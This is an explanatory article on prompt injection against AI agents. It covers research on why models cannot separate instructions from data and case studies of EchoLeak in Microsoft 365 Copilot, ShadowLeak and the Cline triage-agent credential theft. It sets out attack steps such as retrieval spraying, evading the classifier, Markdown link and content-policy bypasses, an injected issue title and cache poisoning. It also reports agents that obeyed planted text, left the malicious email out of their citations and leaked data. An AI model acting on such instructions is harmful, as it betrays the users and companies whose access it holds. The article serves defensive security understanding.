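# Steering AI agents from outside: attacks through the inputs of models that run code and take commands

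## How an AI agent takes commands, and what an intruder used to need

An AI agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that software runs in a loop so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. The software offers the model *tools*, which are functions for tasks such as running a shell command, reading a file or sending a message, and runs the ones the model requests. People now let agents read their email, sort bug reports and operate devices at home, often with the owner's logins. An agent's *privilege* is what those logins and tools allow it to read, change or send.

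Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text where a language model will read it, worded so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The usual result with a plain chatbot is a bad answer, but an attack on an agent can do more harm. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points to the memory that agents keep between sessions, their many-step plans, and their access to browsers, file systems and payment services. Chu also notes that harm can come from a combination of actions, each of which the agent had permission to take.

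### The agent loop

Suppose that someone asks an assistant to summarise the unread mail in her inbox.

1. The operator (the company or developer that runs the assistant) has written standing instructions about what the assistant is for and what it must not do. The software puts these at the start of the *context*, the single sequence of text that the model reads before each step, along with a description of every tool.
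2. The owner types her request, and the software adds it to the context.
3. The software sends the whole context to the model. The model has no way to open a mailbox. It writes a short structured request that names a tool and its arguments: read the inbox, unread messages only.
4. The software runs that request with the owner's credentials and gets back eleven emails.
5. The software appends the emails to the context and sends the lengthened text to the model again.
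6. The model either requests another tool call (one email has an attachment, say, and the summary needs it) or writes the summary, which ends the loop.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes much the same one for developers who build on its Claude models. The model, as Anthropic puts it, "never runs anything on its own". Unless somebody has built in a further check, the software executes each request it gets from the model, such as the one to read the inbox, whether or not the request is sensible.

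Bolin explains that each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, followed by the latest tool call and its output. An email that enters the context at step 5 is therefore still part of the model's input ten tool calls later, when the model might be choosing whom to write to. In long sessions, however, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version.

Before step 5, the operator and the owner had written everything in the context. The emails that enter at step 5 could come from anyone who knows the address, which makes them *untrusted input*, content that someone other than the operator or the authorised user could have written. When they move from the inbox to the context, they cross a *trust boundary*, the line in a system where material from less trusted parties enters more trusted parts. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and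 colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's inputs by how far designers usually trust them. The operator's and the user's prompts count as trusted and tool results as untrusted, with reference databases and training data somewhere between. An agent holds the prompts, the tool results and any retrieved documents in one context, whereas an ordinary program would receive such inputs through separate interfaces.

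### Why labels in the context do not bind the model

Developers do mark where each piece of text comes from. Every item in a Codex prompt has a role, and Bolin gives the order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant. Anthropic's interface puts tool results in a message with the user role, inside a block that identifies them as tool output. Many developers also wrap outside content in tags and tell the model to treat whatever is between the tags as data.

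A compiler or database has a parser, which works out the structure of its input from a fixed grammar. Once the parser has established that certain characters form a quoted string, it treats them as a string, whatever the words inside mean. A language model has no such stage. The tags are more text in the same sequence, and training has made them influence what the model writes next, but the wording of the emails influences it too. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word).

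*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a real test of a similar mailbox assistant, using an email client simulated with Microsoft's Phi-3-medium model. The model's instructions allowed it to send mail at the user's request but told it never to act on requests found inside emails. The researchers put the emails between tags and asked for a summary. In one email, which was not an attack, a man called Daniel wrote to a colleague about a team-building event and urgently asked for a confirmation. The model called the send function despite its instructions.

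Zverev and colleagues went on to define the missing property. Write $g(s,d)$ for the distribution of a model's outputs when it receives instructions $s$ and data $d$. Now take a *probe* $x$, a short extra task, and put it in one place or the other:

$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and the expectation averages over many triples of instructions, data and probe. A model that separated instructions from data would behave very differently in the two cases, since it would carry out the probe in one and only process it in the other. A model that simply joined its two inputs would receive the same text both times, so its score would be exactly zero.

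Nobody can compute that expectation directly for a commercial model, so the team built a proxy from 9,160 test cases. In one, the model must judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, but the passage also contains a request for the name of a group of crows. If the output contains the word "murder", the model answered the request instead of analysing it. The proxy score uses only the cases where the model produces the expected word when the request is in the instructions. It is the share of those cases where the word is absent when the request is in the data. No model they tested reached high separation. Better prompts and extra training either helped little or made the models less useful. Those models are now more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, though the definition still holds.

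More recently, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise a passage's label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the labels' effect on those activations. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. With correct labels, the classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed all the labels, and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as user text. The classifier's result therefore depended on the style of the passages and hardly at all on their labels.

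An attacker's text can register inside the model as a command from the user if it sounds like one, even under a label that marks it as a web page. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where their classifier detected the least confusion about roles in the model to 70% where it detected the most. This is a correlation, but they also tested the effect of phrasing directly. When they reworded planted passages that imitated the model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic phrasing, success fell from 61% to 10%.

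Developers train models to ignore commands that appear in data, and the models usually do. In the same paper, plain fake commands hidden in a web page worked in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model but one (26% on gpt-oss-20b). But even a strong tendency to ignore these commands gives less protection than a parser's rule, which doesn't let a small fraction of them through.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

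The first reports date from May 2022, when Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection" and a Twitter user raised the possibility of "a prompt-injection attack" on services built on GPT-3. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" in September. These reports concerned *direct* injection, in which the attacker types into the application himself and the developer is the victim. For example, a translation service might paste the visitor's text below the developer's instruction to translate it into French, and the visitor might enter text that tells the model to forget the translation and write something else.

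Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced *indirect* prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, the user is innocent, and the attacker's text reaches the model through content it reads while working for that user. The attacker can put the text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email it to someone whose assistant opens their mail. The attacker never needs an account on the target system. Greshake and colleagues compared letting a model process retrieved text to letting a computer run arbitrary code.

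The researchers demonstrated the idea on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by hiding instructions in a web page's HTML comments, which the chatbot could read from a browser sidebar but the user could not see. Microsoft's filters ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak into the chat window, but they did not stop similar text that came from a web page. For more ambitious attacks, the researchers built their own assistant on GPT-4, with tools for email, web addresses, contacts and memory. In one demonstration, an assistant already under the attacker's influence fetched new instructions from the attacker's server, which told it to talk like a pirate, before answering its user. In another, the injected text made the assistant save part of the attack in its long-term memory. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes from the last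 conversation, which restarted the attack. In a third, the assistant forwarded the injected message to everyone in the address book, whose own assistants might then read it.

All of these demonstrations used prepared content, and the home-made assistant could not contact any real system. The paper reports examples rather than success rates, and the injections tested on code-completion tools were much less effective in larger projects. It showed in early 2023 that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would work against a product in daily use.

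*Jailbreaking*, which is easy to confuse with either form of injection, means getting a model to produce what its maker has trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The problem in jailbreaking is the content of the request, while in prompt injection it is who is asking. A request to send a confirmation email is harmless in itself, and the assistant should have complied if the owner of the mailbox had made it. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests does little against prompt injection because, as Zverev and colleagues argue, the same request is right or wrong depending on its source. The categories can overlap, as when a user disguises his message as the operator's instructions to get forbidden content.

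### Stating the threat

Security engineers argue about attacks like these in terms of a *threat model*, a statement of what a system has to protect, from whom, and on what assumptions. It has four parts:

- **Assets:** what the attacker wants to read, change or disable. For the mailbox assistant these are the contents of the mailbox and the ability to send mail in the owner's name.
- **The attacker's position:** where he stands in relation to the system. Here he is outside it, with no account, and knows an email address.
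- **The attacker's capabilities:** what he can do from there. He can write any text he likes and send it as often as he likes. He may guess which assistant the owner uses and practise on a copy. He cannot see her screen or alter the model.
- **Trust assumptions:** what the designers take for granted. The owner and the operator are honest, the software runs tool calls faithfully, and the model will treat the emails as material to summarise.

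Indirect injection breaks the last of those assumptions. The capabilities on the list are modest and match what researchers now study. In 28 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, the attacker had no access to the model's internals. In 30, the attacker aimed to change what the system did, and in four, to obtain private data.

### The conventional intrusion

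If the owner had no assistant, the attacker could still email her, but nothing would happen when the email arrived or when she read it. To get any further toward the same aim, he would need one of three openings.

An intruder used to need one of three things. The first was a flaw in software, such as one that makes a mail server run part of a malformed message as code. Finding such a flaw takes skill or money, and the vendor's patch closes it for every customer who installs it. The second was a stolen credential, such as a password that the owner reused on a site that leaked it, or an access key that a developer left in public code. The third was a person to deceive, typically with a message that leads to a fake login page or persuades the reader to open a program disguised as an invoice.

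After getting in, the attacker runs his own code on the machine he has reached, which seldom holds what he wants. So he searches it for more passwords, raises his privileges and moves to other machines on the network (*lateral movement*). To keep his access, he installs a program that periodically contacts his server for orders, through a channel called *command and control*. Finally, he gathers the data and moves it out to a place where he can read it, which is called *exfiltration*.

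The order of these steps varies, and an intruder with the right password may skip several. But most steps require work, and most leave a sign that defenders can look for, such as an unfamiliar process, a login from the wrong country or a laptop that calls the same unknown server every ten minutes. Much of the security industry sells products that watch for these signs.

### SQL injection, and how programmers stopped it

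Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a software flaw it closely resembles. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a web page has a box for a surname, and the program builds its query by joining a command to find all customers with that name, an opening quotation mark, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the quoted text early, and the database reads the rest of the entry as part of the command. If the rest is written in SQL, the database runs it. David C notes that an attacker can use such a box to extract or modify an entire database.

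A *parameterised query* prevents SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the surname and passes the visitor's text to the database separately, as a value. The database determines the command's structure from the programmer's text alone. Even if the visitor types quotation marks or a complete, valid SQL command, the database searches for a customer with that name. The programmer doesn't need to detect attacks, because nothing entered in that position can be a command. David C puts the peak of SQL injection at around 2010. After a decade of breaches, better defaults made it rare in websites.

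Telephone companies had already faced a similar problem. In the 1960s, callers could make free calls from AT&T pay phones by playing a tone of 2,600 hertz, which a toy whistle from a cereal packet could produce. This worked because the network carried its control signals on the same line as the voices. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a 2024 essay, recounts how changing the tones or keeping them secret never fixed the general problem. A new signalling system fixed it in the 1980s by carrying commands on a separate channel, so whistling into the phone no longer had any effect.

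A prompt has no equivalent of the SQL placeholder, which keeps data separate from commands. Schneier on Security argues that language models are useful because they mix the two. The owner of a mailbox wants her emails to affect the assistant's output, and she may well want an email to affect what the assistant does next. If a message says that a meeting has moved to Thursday, for example, the assistant should update the calendar. A surname in a database query never has to change what the database does next. David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was.

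### The confused deputy

He suggests a different comparison, with a problem older than the web. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, found that it did, and let it overwrite the bills.

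The user had no permission to access that file, and he never tried to open it himself. He supplied its name, and a program that did have permission opened it for him. A program misused in this way is called a *confused deputy*. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence from Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file.

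The obvious fixes all had problems. Checking for the billing file's name would not protect the other sensitive files in the directory, and banning writes to the whole directory would block users who were allowed to write there. The engineers did add a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but they soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it a capability for his output file. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass.

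The mailbox assistant has the same problem as the compiler. It acts with the owner's authority, but the author of an email, who has none, can influence how it uses that authority. The compiler was easier to fix because its programmers knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could attach the right permission to each. In the assistant, one model reads the owner's request and the stranger's email together and then produces a tool call, which doesn't show which of the two prompted it. David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy".

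Hardy also asked when the compiler's code, which was correct when written, had become wrong. He answered that it went wrong on the day the engineers gave the compiler its licence to write in SYSX. Similarly, an assistant that can only summarise mail becomes a different security problem when somebody adds a tool for sending it.

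## An email that made an office assistant leak files: EchoLeak, 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and the rest of Microsoft's office software. An employee can ask it to summarise her recent mail or find what the company knows about a project, and it answers from the material she has access to. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could obtain some of that material by sending her an email. They named the attack EchoLeak and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

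The fullest account is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), from the team that built the attack. It explains each step and each protection the attack had to get past. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later academic case study that draws on public material and does not reproduce the attack.

### Getting the email retrieved

Copilot uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Before the model answers a question, the software searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, and puts any text that looks relevant into the model's context. Anyone can add text to what Copilot searches by emailing the employee, even though only people inside the organisation can ask it questions.

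Copilot reads an email only if its search selects it, unlike an assistant told to summarise all unread mail, and the attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask. Such search systems commonly convert each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together, and return the passages nearest to the question. A short email has only one embedding, so only a narrow range of questions would retrieve it.

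Ravia's solution, which he calls "RAG spraying", is to occupy many points, either by sending many emails or by sending a long one that the search system will cut into chunks. The team first considered scattering copies of the text by adding random characters and swapping letters for symbols. In a test on one of OpenAI's embedding models, such changes lowered the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7, less than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". The researchers expected a language model to still understand the altered text. But they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, or even whether its search worked this way, so they couldn't tell which points the copies would occupy.

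They settled for a cruder method and wrote one long email in sections. They presented each section as a guide to a common office topic, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in every section. Copilot then retrieved the email when they asked about various topics, though Ravia does not report how often.

### Getting the instructions past the classifier

Microsoft had put a classifier in front of the model to detect planted instructions and keep them out of the context. It missed this email because the researchers had written the instructions as if they were for the employee, without mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Office emails often ask people to compile or send things, so a filter that blocked all such requests would make the assistant useless for mail. Ravia adds that developers need good collections of real prompt injections to train such a classifier,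 and these are scarce.

The planted text was an instruction to write the most sensitive information in Copilot's context into a web address on the attacker's server. That context could include the whole conversation so far, any documents the search had fetched, and background details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Suppose the employee had spent the morning asking Copilot about a planned takeover, then asked in the same conversation how much leave she had left. The leave question would bring the attacker's email into a context that still contained the takeover discussion.

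Copilot's permissions did not prevent this, since the employee was allowed to read her own files and Copilot was reading them for her. Copilot was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Ravia calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

The email also asked its reader never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot normally cites the sources of its answers, but it left out this email, the only source that could have made the employee suspicious.

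### Getting the data out through the answer

Copilot could not send an email on its own, so the attackers used its answer to carry the data. The text after the site name in a web address goes to the server with the request, and the server's owner can read it in the logs. If Copilot's answer contained an address on the attackers' server with a secret written into it, the secret would leave the company as soon as anything opened that address.

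Microsoft had anticipated leaks through links, so Copilot's software removed links to outside sites before the user could click them. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for links, headings and images. The filter detected links in the usual notation, where the address comes directly after the link's text, but missed those where a label follows the text and the address appears elsewhere, as in a footnote. This gap alone let the researchers leak data, but only if the employee clicked the link.

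They removed the need for a click by having Copilot produce an image instead of a link. A browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the page, so displaying the answer would send the request. The link filter also covered images, but it had the same gap.

The last barrier was a *content security policy*, a list of sites from which a browser may load content for a given page. The policy for Copilot's page allowed images from a few dozen addresses, most of them Microsoft's own, but not from the attacker's server. The researchers searched the permitted addresses for a service that would fetch a page from another site on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams without that condition. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy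 allowed, and Teams requested the attacker's address, which contained the secret.

In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes *probabilistic* defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from *deterministic* ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The classifier was probabilistic, so it could be expected to fail occasionally, and in this case it did. The link filter and the content policy were closer to deterministic. As far as the published accounts show, both applied their rules correctly, but the rules were wrong. The filter's rules covered only some of Markdown's notations, and the policy trusted a service that would fetch pages from anywhere. Programmers can correct such mistakes exactly, but they can't correct the classifier in the same way, because nobody can list every way of phrasing a request so that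 it sounds like office mail.

### What "zero-click" meant

A *zero-click* attack succeeds without the victim opening a message, following a link or approving anything. Security researchers previously used the term mostly for attacks on mobile phones. EchoLeak worked even if the employee never opened the email, but she did have to use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral assume in their threat model that the victim "will at least occasionally invoke Copilot" during normal work.

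*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning the user's mail in the background, which suggests that the attack would begin as soon as the email arrived. In Ravia's more technical account, the email stays in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question that brings it up. If so, the attacker controls neither the timing of the leak nor its contents, which depend on what the employee is working on.

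EchoLeak was new mainly because it needed no click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack on the same product, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. That attack needed the user to click the link, and Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. Leaks through images, which need no click, were also known. An earlier post on the security blog Embrace The Red, *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, mentions that Microsoft had fixed one in Bing Chat and Anthropic one in Claude. According to Ravia, those demonstrations had generally lacked a way to start without the user pointing the chatbot at the attacker's content.

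Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. That claim seems too strong. In a blog post, Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He blames the "lethal trifecta" of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out.

### The severity score

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's standard scale. The US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is high rather than critical. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces both assessments and shows where they differ.

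Both assessors judged that an attacker could work over the network, with little difficulty, no privileges and no action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality could be high. Those judgements about ease of attack produce an exploitability score of 3.9 in each case. Microsoft also counted a small effect on the integrity of data and decided that the *scope* had changed, meaning that a flaw in one component harmed something under the control of another. This raised its impact score from 3.6 to 4.7. CVSS adds the two scores and, where the scope has changed, multiplies the total by 1.08:

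$$1.08\times(3.9+4.7)\approx 9.3\qquad\text{against}\qquad 3.9+3.6=7.5$$

Most of the gap therefore comes from different judgments about whether an assistant crosses a security boundary when it discloses its user's files. CVSS was designed for conventional software, where it is usually clearer which component controls what. Neither figure measures how likely anyone was to use the attack or how often it would have worked.

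### The fix, and whether anyone used the flaw

Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could fix the flaw for every customer at once. In its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft says that the flaw is fully mitigated, that users don't need to do anything, and that it published the advisory for transparency.

The repair took about five months. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, told Goldman that this was very long for such a flaw, partly because Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. He said Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. Aim held back its research until the work was finished.

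The advisory does not explain what Microsoft changed. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some situations. Microsoft says its general policy is to design systems so that an injection does no harm even when it succeeds. It had already fixed an earlier image leak, reported by the researcher Johann Rehberger, by blocking the route the data took out. Repairs like these stop the data from leaving, but the model might still follow the instructions in the email.

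Reddy and Gujral go further and propose that Copilot answer from internal sources alone unless the user asks for outside ones. EchoLeak would then fail at the start, because the email would never enter the context alongside the company's files. But an employee who asks where a project stands would get an answer that leaves out the client's emails, unless she remembered to ask for them. Reddy and Gujral rate this and seven other measures against each step of the attack, but only in theory, since they ran no experiments.

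Nobody has reported a real victim. Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, Aim knew of no affected customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 14 June 2025. These statements are not fully independent, because the servers belonged to Microsoft and an outside agency would have had little to examine apart from what Microsoft or a customer told it.

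### What Aim demonstrated, and what it inferred

Aim demonstrated the whole attack on the real product, from an outsider's email to a request that the outsider could read, and Microsoft confirmed the flaw by fixing it. This is stronger evidence than Greshake and colleagues had from their home-made assistant.

Aim did not publish a success rate for any step. An attacker needed the search to retrieve his email, the classifier to miss it, the model to follow its instructions, and something valuable to be in the context at the time. Any of these conditions could fail to hold, but he could send as many emails as he liked. Ravia writes that the attack could take "any data" from Copilot's context. That context held only what the conversation and the search had brought in from material this one employee could open, not every file in the company. Microsoft's controls for keeping labelled files out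 of Copilot should therefore have reduced the possible loss, even if, as Ravia believes, no setting would have prevented the attack.

Aim's warnings about extortion campaigns and about similar flaws in other companies' agents were predictions. Aim also sold protection against this type of attack, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about its broader claims, but not to doubt the flaw itself.

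### An intrusion without an intruder

Copilot found the data using the read access it needed for its job, and sent it out by answering a question. The attacker ran no code on the company's machines, stole no password, and didn't have to deceive the employee, who might never have seen his email. The link filter and the content policy had ordinary software flaws, but these only gave the data a way out.

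This gives security staff little to notice. An email arrives with no attachment, an employee asks her AI assistant a question, and her browser requests an image from a Microsoft address. To recognise the theft, someone would have to connect the email with the assistant's answer, which did not mention the email, or look closely at the address of an image that may not have appeared.

A related attack called ShadowLeak left even less evidence for the target's company to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a crafted email with hidden instructions directed ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find sensitive mail in a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing what it found. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and her employer's monitoring software might not have recorded anything. Researchers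 reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Like EchoLeak, ShadowLeak was a demonstration with no known victims.

Fixing one leak in Copilot did not fix the others. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another, through the preview of web content in Copilot's output. Microsoft has since patched it as CVE-2026-24299. In June 2026, The Next Web reported on SearchLeak, in which researchers at the security company Varonis combined three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search. This time the victim had to click a link, but it was a genuine microsoft.com link, and clicking it once could have exposed her emails, calendar entries and indexed files.

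## An issue title that led to stolen publishing credentials: Cline, 2026

None of the attacks on Copilot had a known victim. In February 2026, however, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, which was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. Eight days earlier, *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), had described how anyone with a GitHub account could steal Cline's publishing credentials by filing a bug report with a specially worded title.

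### Build systems and their shared cache

Cline keeps its code on GitHub, where any user can report a bug by opening an *issue*. It also uses GitHub Actions, GitHub's automated build system. A *workflow* is a file that lists steps to run automatically, for example when someone opens an issue or at a set time each night. GitHub runs the steps on a *runner*, usually a virtual machine that it discards afterwards. According to Microsoft (2026), a runner may receive the project's code, the text of its issues, a token for acting on the project, and keys for cloud services or for publishing packages.

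Each runner starts fresh. To avoid downloading the same packages on every run, workflows save folders in a cache, each under a name called a *key*, and later runs restore them. Khan points out that any workflow on a project's main branch can read and write this cache, even if its file has no caching step. Two workflows with different secrets can therefore rely on the same stored files.

Build systems were designed to run steps that the maintainers wrote in advance. An agent in a workflow chooses its own steps after reading the issue, which anyone could have written if the project is public.

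### Cline's triage agent

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to sort and answer new issues. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 through claude-code-action, Anthropic's version of its coding agent for GitHub workflows. By default, claude-code-action runs only for people with write access to the project, which most people who report bugs don't have. Cline changed a setting so that any GitHub user could trigger the agent, and gave the agent tools for running shell commands, editing files and fetching web pages. In *PromptPwnd*, a warning published by the security company Aikido on 4 December, Daelman had called this setting "extremely dangerous".

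The agent's own credentials gave it little privilege. The maintainers had restricted its GitHub token so that it could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. The only other secret directly exposed on the runner was the API key for Claude.

### From the title to the tokens

The workflow pasted the title of each new issue into Claude's prompt, next to the maintainers' instructions. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message saying the agent needed to install a helper package before continuing. He tried it on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own API key, and Claude complied in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made.

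The package seemed to come from Cline itself. GitHub users can make their own copies of a project, called *forks*, and Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that a change saved in a fork is also available at an address under the original project. Claude installed the package with one ordinary command in npm, the standard installer for JavaScript. A package can include a script that npm runs before installing it, and the attacker had written this one. Claude saw the command and its output but not the script, so training it to refuse suspicious code would not have helped.

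The attacker could now run programs on the triage runner, but the publishing tokens were elsewhere. A separate workflow built and published a test version of Cline at about 2 a.m. UTC each night and restored its packages from the shared cache. GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage workflow had no permission to delete one. But each project gets 10 GB of free cache, and when it exceeds that limit, GitHub discards the least recently used entries. An attacker could save more than 10 GB of junk, wait for GitHub to discard the real entries, and store his own files under their keys. Khan had already released an open-source tool, Cacheract, that automates this.

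A recent change at GitHub made this easier. GitHub used to discard excess cache entries once a day. Khan writes that it now does so immediately, but GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) gives the interval as an hour. An hour's wait would not have mattered much to an attacker who had until 2 a.m. Since November 2025, projects have been able to pay for a larger cache (GitHub, 2025), which an attacker would need more junk to fill.

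When the nightly job restored the planted files, it would run the attacker's code on a runner that held three publishing tokens, one each for npm, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. The last two sites distribute extensions for code editors.

Khan tested the first part of this chain, in which Claude installs the package. He worked out the rest from Cline's public workflow files and from his experience using the cache technique on other projects.

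### Why a nightly token could publish a production release

A thief with any one of the three nightly tokens could publish a release to ordinary users, even though Cline kept its nightly and production releases in separate workflows. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX tie a token to a publisher, not to one extension, and Cline published both versions of its extension under the same identity. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for the nightly and production versions of its command-line program.

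Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, which had reduced the risk. But that approval was part of Cline's own workflow, and someone with a token can bypass the workflow by uploading a release directly to npm.

### The report, the wrong token and the release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

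The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. He passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every publishing token. But it had not revoked the exposed npm token. According to Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the team had deleted the wrong token, then checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one.

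At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that the security company StepSecurity flagged it 14 minutes later. Earlier releases had come from GitHub Actions with a signed record of their origin, but this one was published manually from a user account. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later.

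The figure of about 4,000 downloads also comes from Likhith. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports this as roughly 4,000 developer systems, but build systems also download packages, and one machine can download the same package more than once.

The intruder had changed only the package's description file, adding a script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands on its owner's computer. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) rates the incident low in severity because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Likhith thinks installing OpenClaw without permission was dangerous, because it keeps running in the background with access to files and passwords. According to Rizwan, nobody took any user data. A malicious release of the editor extension could have done far more harm, because Cline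 claims more than five million installs and many editors update extensions automatically. Cline's audit found no unauthorised release of the extension.

### How the intruder probably got in

Cline has confirmed that the triage agent was vulnerable and that an intruder published version 2.3.0 using a token Cline had failed to revoke. It has not said how the intruder obtained the token. Rizwan describes the route through the agent and the cache as one an attacker could have taken.

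Cline removed the vulnerable workflow on the day Khan disclosed the flaw, so Snyk can't be quite right that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days later. If the token leaked through the agent, it leaked earlier. Khan had noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. A cleanup step had failed without printing anything, as it does when Cacheract malfunctions. He concluded that somebody had probably poisoned the cache and called the triage agent the most obvious way in, though he wasn't sure.

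Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found stronger evidence in a public archive of GitHub activity. On 28 January, an account with a name resembling GitHub's opened an issue on Cline's repository. The title contained an instruction for the agent to install a package, in wording close to Khan's, and the package's install script fetched more code from the internet. Five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Khan had run his tests in a public copy of the repository, so a stranger could have found the idea there before he published it.

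Bargury is highly confident that this account stole the token and published the release, probably as a bug hunter's demonstration. The archived issue shows that somebody attempted the attack, and the nightly jobs began failing three days later. But the published reports contain no log of the agent running the command and no direct evidence connecting the account to the release on 17 February. The best available explanation is that the attacker got in through the agent, but this is still an inference.

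### Which parts were new

Most steps in the chain were already known attacks on build systems: hiding code in an install script, passing off a fork's code as the original project's, poisoning a cache and misusing a token with too much authority. Snyk compares the case to the 2024 compromise of the Python package Ultralytics, in which attackers used a badly configured workflow to get their code into the build and publish malicious releases.

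This attack was new in how the outsider got in. He could ask in English for a command to be run, and the agent would run it. Previously, an outsider had to get the build system to run code he had contributed, or take over a maintainer's account. Rizwan says that giving a model a shell in this setting amounts to giving one to every GitHub user.
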